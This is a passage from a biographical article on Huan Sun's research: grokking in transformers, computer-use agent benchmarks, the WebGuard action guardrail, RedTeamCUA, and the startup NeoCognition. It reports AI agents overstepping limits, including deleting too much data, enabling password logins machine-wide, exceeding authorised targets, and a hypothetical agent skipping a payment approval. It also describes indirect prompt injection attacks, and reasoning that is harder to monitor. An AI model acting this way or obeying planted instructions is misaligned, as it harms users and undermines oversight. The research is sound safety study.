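HippoRAG keeps new knowledge outside the model. The same month, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied implicit reasoning with facts stored in a model's own parameters. Implicit reasoning is reasoning that a model does inside its network, without writing out the steps. Language models at the time often couldn't combine two facts this way, even when they knew both. For example, a model might know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but be unable to directly give the birth year of Barack's wife.

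The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on invented facts so that they could control exactly what each model saw. The rule for combining two facts, called composition, was

(h, r₁, b) ∧ (b, r₂, t) ⇒ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

In the example, h is Barack, r₁ is "wife", b is Michelle, r₂ is "born in" and t is 1964. The training data included all the individual facts, but the team left 5% of them out of every training combination. The team could then test the model both on new combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations and on combinations of facts it had seen only alone.

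After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised over 99% of its training data but got at most 9.2% of the first test right. The team kept training it for around 50 times as long, and accuracy on that test rose to almost 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. But accuracy on the second test stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

The team also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. Grokking happened again, but this time the models could also use facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training.

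To find out why, the team looked for the circuits, or chains of internal computation, that produce an answer. They replaced one internal state at a time with the state from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. In composition tasks, the lower layers of the network look up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle) and the upper layers look up the second (Michelle's birth year). The upper layers must therefore store their own copy of the second fact, and training puts it there only if the fact has served as the second step in some training example. In comparison tasks, the lower layers look up both ages at once and the upper layers only compare them. A single copy of each fact is enough, so the model can compare facts it learned only individually.

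The circuits may also explain why grokking happens. With A single facts and φ combined facts for each one, memorising everything means storing (1 + φ)A facts, while the two-step circuit needs at most 2A. In the main experiment φ was 7.2, so memorising everything meant storing 8.2A facts. Training includes a penalty on large parameters, which gradually favours the circuit that stores fewer facts. This explanation fits the findings that a higher φ and a stronger penalty each made grokking faster, while more data at the same φ made no difference. Letting layers share parameters also improved composition with facts the model had seen only alone, as the account of the circuits predicts.

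In a harder comparison task, where the model had to find connecting facts among thousands, a grokked transformer got 99.3% right. The best result from GPT-4-Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro was 37.3%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The comparison was uneven because the small model had trained on those facts at length, while the large ones received them only in a prompt. The experiments show that a transformer can learn this kind of reasoning, but they used invented facts and small networks, so it is unclear how far the explanation applies to commercial models.

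Implicit reasoning also leaves nothing for people to read, and Su's essay had listed easier explanation as one of the benefits of thinking in language. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved, without written steps, maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

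### Collaborators and recognition

Huan Sun co-wrote all three web-agent papers and the grokking paper. Among the younger researchers, Yu Gu contributed to both Mind2Web and HippoRAG, and Boshi Wang worked on Mind2Web before leading the grokking study. Xiang Yue began work on the grokking study as a co-author at Ohio State and had moved to Carnegie Mellon University by the time it came out.

Two of Su's papers on topics other than agents received honors in June 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. BioCLIP, an image model for the tree of life, won the Best Student Paper Award. Samuel Stevens and Jiaman Wu led it, with Su, Wei-Lun Chao and Tanya Berger-Wolf among the co-authors. MMMU, which tests how well models understand and reason about images and text across many academic subjects, was a Best Paper Finalist. Yue led that project with Su and Wenhu Chen, who had written papers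 with Su since the Santa Barbara years. Su was still an assistant professor in September 2024, when the NeurIPS conference accepted HippoRAG and the grokking paper, and had become an associate professor by 2026.

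## Computer-use agents, their risks and the company NeoCognition, 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 essay *Computer Use*, Su argued that AI had become very good at mathematics and code but was still poor at everyday work on a computer. Su saw this as a modern form of Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers do well at intelligence tests and checkers than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. In 1966, for example, an MIT laboratory gave students a summer to write a program that could describe the objects in a picture, but it took about five decades before computers could do this well.

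Mathematics and code follow explicit rules, whereas every website and company has its own way of doing things. An "issue" in GitHub is much the same as a "ticket" in Jira or a "card" in Trello. Some shops make customers log in before they pay, while others take the payment first. A web page also shows only part of the program behind it, so an agent has to infer the rest. People rarely write down which groceries they prefer or how their company approves purchases, so the agent lacks that information too. Su thought it implausible that one fixed model could capture all this, and expected reliable agents to combine a model with parts that adapt to each environment.

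Su thought many unsupervised uses would require an agent to complete about 95% of its tasks. Agents at the time completed 30% to 60% of tasks on academic tests. That target is hard to reach because errors accumulate, as they did in Mind2Web. If a task has ten independent steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right. Real steps aren't independent, though, because an agent can notice and undo a mistake, and an early misunderstanding can spoil the steps that follow.

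Su also claimed that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had "hit a wall" because developers had nearly used up the public internet. He suggested that computer use could supply the next large source of data. A research paper leaves out the searches and failed experiments behind it, but an agent that did the research could learn from the whole process. Su expected agents to fall short of full autonomy for years, and advised developers to start with tedious, low-risk jobs. People never get round to many of these, such as claiming small refunds.

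### Scores since the essay

Agents have improved much faster than the essay suggested. OSWorld tests agents on about 360 tasks in ordinary programs on a Linux computer. On Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the best score for a model without extra tools rose from 43.9% in July 2025 to 86.0% in August 2026. The top entry, an agent that can also write code, reached 90.2%. According to Steel.dev, people scored about 72% on the original OSWorld.

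Scores on Online-Mind2Web, the live-website test from Su's group, have also risen, but they are harder to compare. OpenAI's Operator led the original study with 61.3%. Steel.dev now lists scores of 97.0% and 93.0% from developers who used different automatic graders, and two of about 90% from developers who published the results for all 300 tasks. The choice of grader can change a score substantially. Yutori's Navigator agent got 78.7% from human graders and 64.7% from WebJudge, the automatic grader from Su's Ohio State group, OSU NLP. The group keeps a separate leaderboard for each grading method.

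Most tasks in these tests are short. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and agents get partial credit for meeting some of them, according to the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.1 led Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) in September with a partial score of 77.9%. On the offline tasks of a later version, OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists partial scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Partial scores can be much higher than completion rates. An agent that met 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task would score 89% without completing a single task.

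Su had also called agents slow. In simulations for OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, less than half the human median. OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that the model often navigated web pages and filled out forms at "superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also used Mind2Web to compare speeds.

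Models still make basic mistakes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to find where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Errors included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

These results weaken Su's argument that a single general model can't cope with the variety of software. They are less informative about how such a model would handle a company's private systems and unwritten rules, because OSWorld consists of what Epoch AI calls simple, realistic tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the best score on Anthropic's page is only 53.9%. Even so, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, while OpenAI's comparison lists 17.4% for Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series.

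The claim about pre-training has also been a poor guide to progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific research tasks, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. These figures don't separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training, so the claim could still be true of pre-training alone. However, OpenAI partly credits pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, and Su's evidence for a wall was that models such as GPT-5 had improved only incrementally.

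### WebGuard: judging an action before it happens

Su wrote in the essay that research on agent safety lagged far behind agent development. The Ohio State group had released two safety studies that year. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) concerns a guardrail, a separate model that checks each action before an agent carries it out. Its co-authors included Su, Sun, Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Xiang Deng, who had led Mind2Web and was by then at Scale AI.

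The guardrail gives each action one of three labels.

- Safe actions have no lasting effect, such as using a search bar.
- Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- High-risk actions have serious or irreversible effects, or may affect other people. Examples are sending an email and deleting an account.

The team defined the task as f(S, A, R) → y, where the model f predicts the label y from the current web page S, the proposed action A and the risk-level definitions R. The user decides which levels should make the agent stop and ask. Outlook's assistant had asked before every state-changing action, while a good guardrail would let an agent ask only about the serious ones.

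To train and test such a model, annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. They spent up to an hour exploring each site and carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do. Existing models did poorly on the test. GPT-4o had the best average accuracy, 57.5%, and OpenAI's o3 caught between 26% and 51% of high-risk actions, depending on the type of website and the form of the input.

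The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on part of the data. The table shows its results before and after training, in per cent.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | High-risk actions caught before | High-risk actions caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on familiar websites | 39.0 | 86.7 | 20.2 | 83.2 |
| New websites of familiar kinds | 42.8 | 87.8 | 21.1 | 90.2 |
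| Rarely visited websites | 26.6 | 84.6 | 14.0 | 86.0 |
| New kinds of website | 38.3 | 75.2 | 22.3 | 66.8 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions caught rose from 20% to 76%. The last row matters most for an agent meant to work anywhere, because it covers social and entertainment websites, which the training data left out. The guardrail missed a third of the high-risk actions on those sites. Zheng and colleagues considered even catching 95% of high-risk actions too low, because one in 20 would still get through.

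The guardrail also raised false alarms. It labelled harmless early steps in a passport application high-risk, as well as a "Checkout" button, although clicking the button doesn't necessarily place an order. Zheng and colleagues concluded that models weren't good enough at predicting how an action would change a page. They suggested adding a better world model, an internal model of how an environment works that lets an agent predict the effects of its actions. Su's company later made the same idea its main goal.

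### RedTeamCUA: agents that follow an attacker's instructions

WebGuard covered harm that agents can cause when no attacker is involved. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a forum comment or a shared file. The attack works because language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from other text. Su had raised a similar worry about malicious tools in 2023.

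Su, Sun and their Ohio State colleague Zhiqiang Lin were among the co-authors. The team connected a virtual Linux computer to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, so that no real system was at risk. They combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software, with 24 harmful outcomes and four variations in wording to make 864 test cases. The simulated attacker could only post text where any user could. In the main test, each agent started on the page with the planted text and had three attempts. The team counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

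Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against GPT-4o, 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against Operator. Operator did better largely because it often stopped to ask a person. When the team simulated an inattentive user who approved everything, attacks on Operator succeeded in 30.9% of cases. GPT-4o tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 92.5% of cases, so in many of them it caused no harm only because it lacked the skill.

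The team later tested newer models on 50 of the most dangerous cases, starting from the beginning of the task. Attacks succeeded in 50% of cases against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% against Claude Opus 4.5. The older model often failed to reach the planted text or finish the harmful task, while the newer ones were competent enough to do both. The rate fell to 50% against Claude Opus 4.6 because it recognised the attack in 25 of the 50 cases, compared with only three for Opus 4.5. The team chose these cases because they had worked best in earlier tests, so the rates are much higher than a typical user would face. Still, the results show that a more capable agent can be more dangerous if its defences have not improved as much. None of the four extra defences the team tried gave adequate protection, and the best detector found only 30% of the planted instructions.

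The research funder Schmidt Sciences is supporting further work by Su, Sun and Lin, through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, to develop a virtual environment for testing and defending computer-use agents under attack.

### Harm from ordinary requests

Su also co-authored *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) with Sun, Song and Yoshua Bengio. The study looked for cases in which an agent does something dangerous although nobody has asked it to or tried to trick it. In one example, a user wanted an account with limited access to a computer, but the agent turned on password logins for every account, which made the whole machine easier to break into.

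Such cases are rare in normal use, so the team wrote software to search for them. It made small changes to the wording of 66 harmless OSWorld tasks, ran the agent, and used the results to revise the requests. Other models checked that each request still sounded realistic and had a safe interpretation. In tasks involving the operating system, the search found harmful behaviour from 72.5% of its starting points with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 85% with Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model tested on a smaller sample. These figures measure how often a deliberate search succeeds, not how often harm occurs in everyday use. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of a sample of the harmful cases.

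Jones and colleagues counted only cases where the agent worked deliberately towards the harmful result, usually because it had misread what the user wanted. Vague requests to clean up files, for instance, led agents to delete too much. The team excluded slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", which they expected better models to stop making. The agents didn't reliably follow basic precautions such as preserving data and limiting the scope of a change. The team thought greater capability alone might not solve this.

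### NeoCognition

Su founded NeoCognition with Deng and Yu Gu, who had led the work on Pangu. According to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*, Su at first resisted investors' pressure to commercialise the research, but changed his mind after deciding that models had become good enough for truly personalised agents. The company spun out of Ohio State in 2025.

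NeoCognition announced $40 million in seed funding on April 21, 2026. Cambium Capital and Walden Catalyst Ventures led the round, and the individual backers included Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan, Databricks co-founder Ion Stoica, and Song. The company then had about 15 employees and planned to sell mainly to established software companies, which could build its agents into their products. It had no public product and had disclosed little about its method. In June, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had no public models or datasets. The page listed recent papers by a team member, but these may not be company work.

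Su told the press that current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time. The Next Web noted that NeoCognition hadn't published a benchmark to support this figure. The figure depends heavily on the task, and by that month a specialised model had reached 80.4% on OSWorld. Su also has a commercial interest in the claim, because NeoCognition's business depends on general agents being too unreliable for companies to use as they are.

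### Intelligence and expertise

Su (2026) set out the thinking behind the company in a conference talk, *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*. Su defined intelligence as the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem from the information available, and expertise as competence built up in a particular setting, which lets someone act reliably, efficiently and with good judgment there. For example, a new assistant might schedule a meeting by finding a time when everyone is free, while an experienced one also knows whose time matters most, how urgent the meeting is and when to break the usual rules.

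According to Su, an intelligent agent without expertise has to search widely every time, perhaps by trying a hundred approaches in parallel, while an expert remembers which few are likely to work. Su called a model that gains intelligence but no expertise "the world's smartest novice", and thought this lack of expertise explained why agents use so much computing power.

Su defined continual learning as "adaptive compression of experience into reusable structures for future behavior". The experience might be past tasks, facts or feedback from people. An agent could compress it into the model's parameters, a set of reusable skills, or a graph like the one in HippoRAG. It could then use the result to recall facts, predict what an action will do, or plan. The compression is adaptive because what the agent has already learned affects what it keeps next. Su believes agents will need both changes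 to the model itself and memory stored outside it.

In the talk, Su raised the idea of "unbounded expertise from bounded intelligence". He imagined a graph with intelligence on one axis and expertise on the other, where a better learning method makes the line steeper. Past some threshold of intelligence, a good enough method might let an agent keep gaining expertise without a stronger model. If so, today's models might already be past that threshold, and developers would have less reason to train ever larger ones.

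Su presented this as a possibility and offered no experiment to support it. The main evidence was that people keep learning all their lives and remain fairly dependable. But that doesn't show that expertise has no limit, or that a fixed model could learn the same way. Researchers would also need a way to measure expertise, which Su listed as an open question. General models have kept getting better at computer use, so a specialist built on an older model may have to compete with a newer generalist.

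Su wants each company to build up its own institutional memory and keep it as a competitive advantage. In the same talk, Su suggested that what agents learn inside companies could become the next great source of training data for general models. Companies might not agree to share that knowledge, and Su didn't explain how both aims could be met.

### Whether expertise makes agents safer

In its funding announcement, NeoCognition (2026) claimed that its agents would be safer in high-stakes settings if they understood their environment more deeply. Some of the group's research supports this. WebGuard's false alarm at the checkout button came from a lack of knowledge, and an agent that had learned how the shop worked would know which click placed the order. A defined domain also has fewer possible actions, so developers can test more of them and block the dangerous ones. In RedTeamCUA, attacks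 succeeded less often when users gave more specific instructions and left the agent less freedom.

However, an agent can be expert at a job and still do it recklessly. Suppose an agent knows a company's payment system thoroughly and has to pay a supplier by the end of the day. The manager who must approve the payment is away, and the agent knows a way around the approval step. It might skip the approval to meet the deadline.

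Su could reply that expertise, as the talk defined it, includes good judgment. But Su also said that experts know when to bend the rules, and an agent that has learned where a company makes exceptions might make one that nobody there would accept. More knowledge helps only if the agent stops when that knowledge conflicts with finishing the task. The harmful cases in the study by Jones and colleagues suggest the same, because the agents often had the skill to do the job safely.

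Developers can also train for caution directly. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is a general model, so specialisation can't explain the improvement. But it is more capable than its predecessor, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training for caution. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor.

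One could test Su's view directly by building two agents on the same model, letting one learn a particular workplace, and then exposing both to misleading instructions and tempting shortcuts there. NeoCognition's announcement included no such results.
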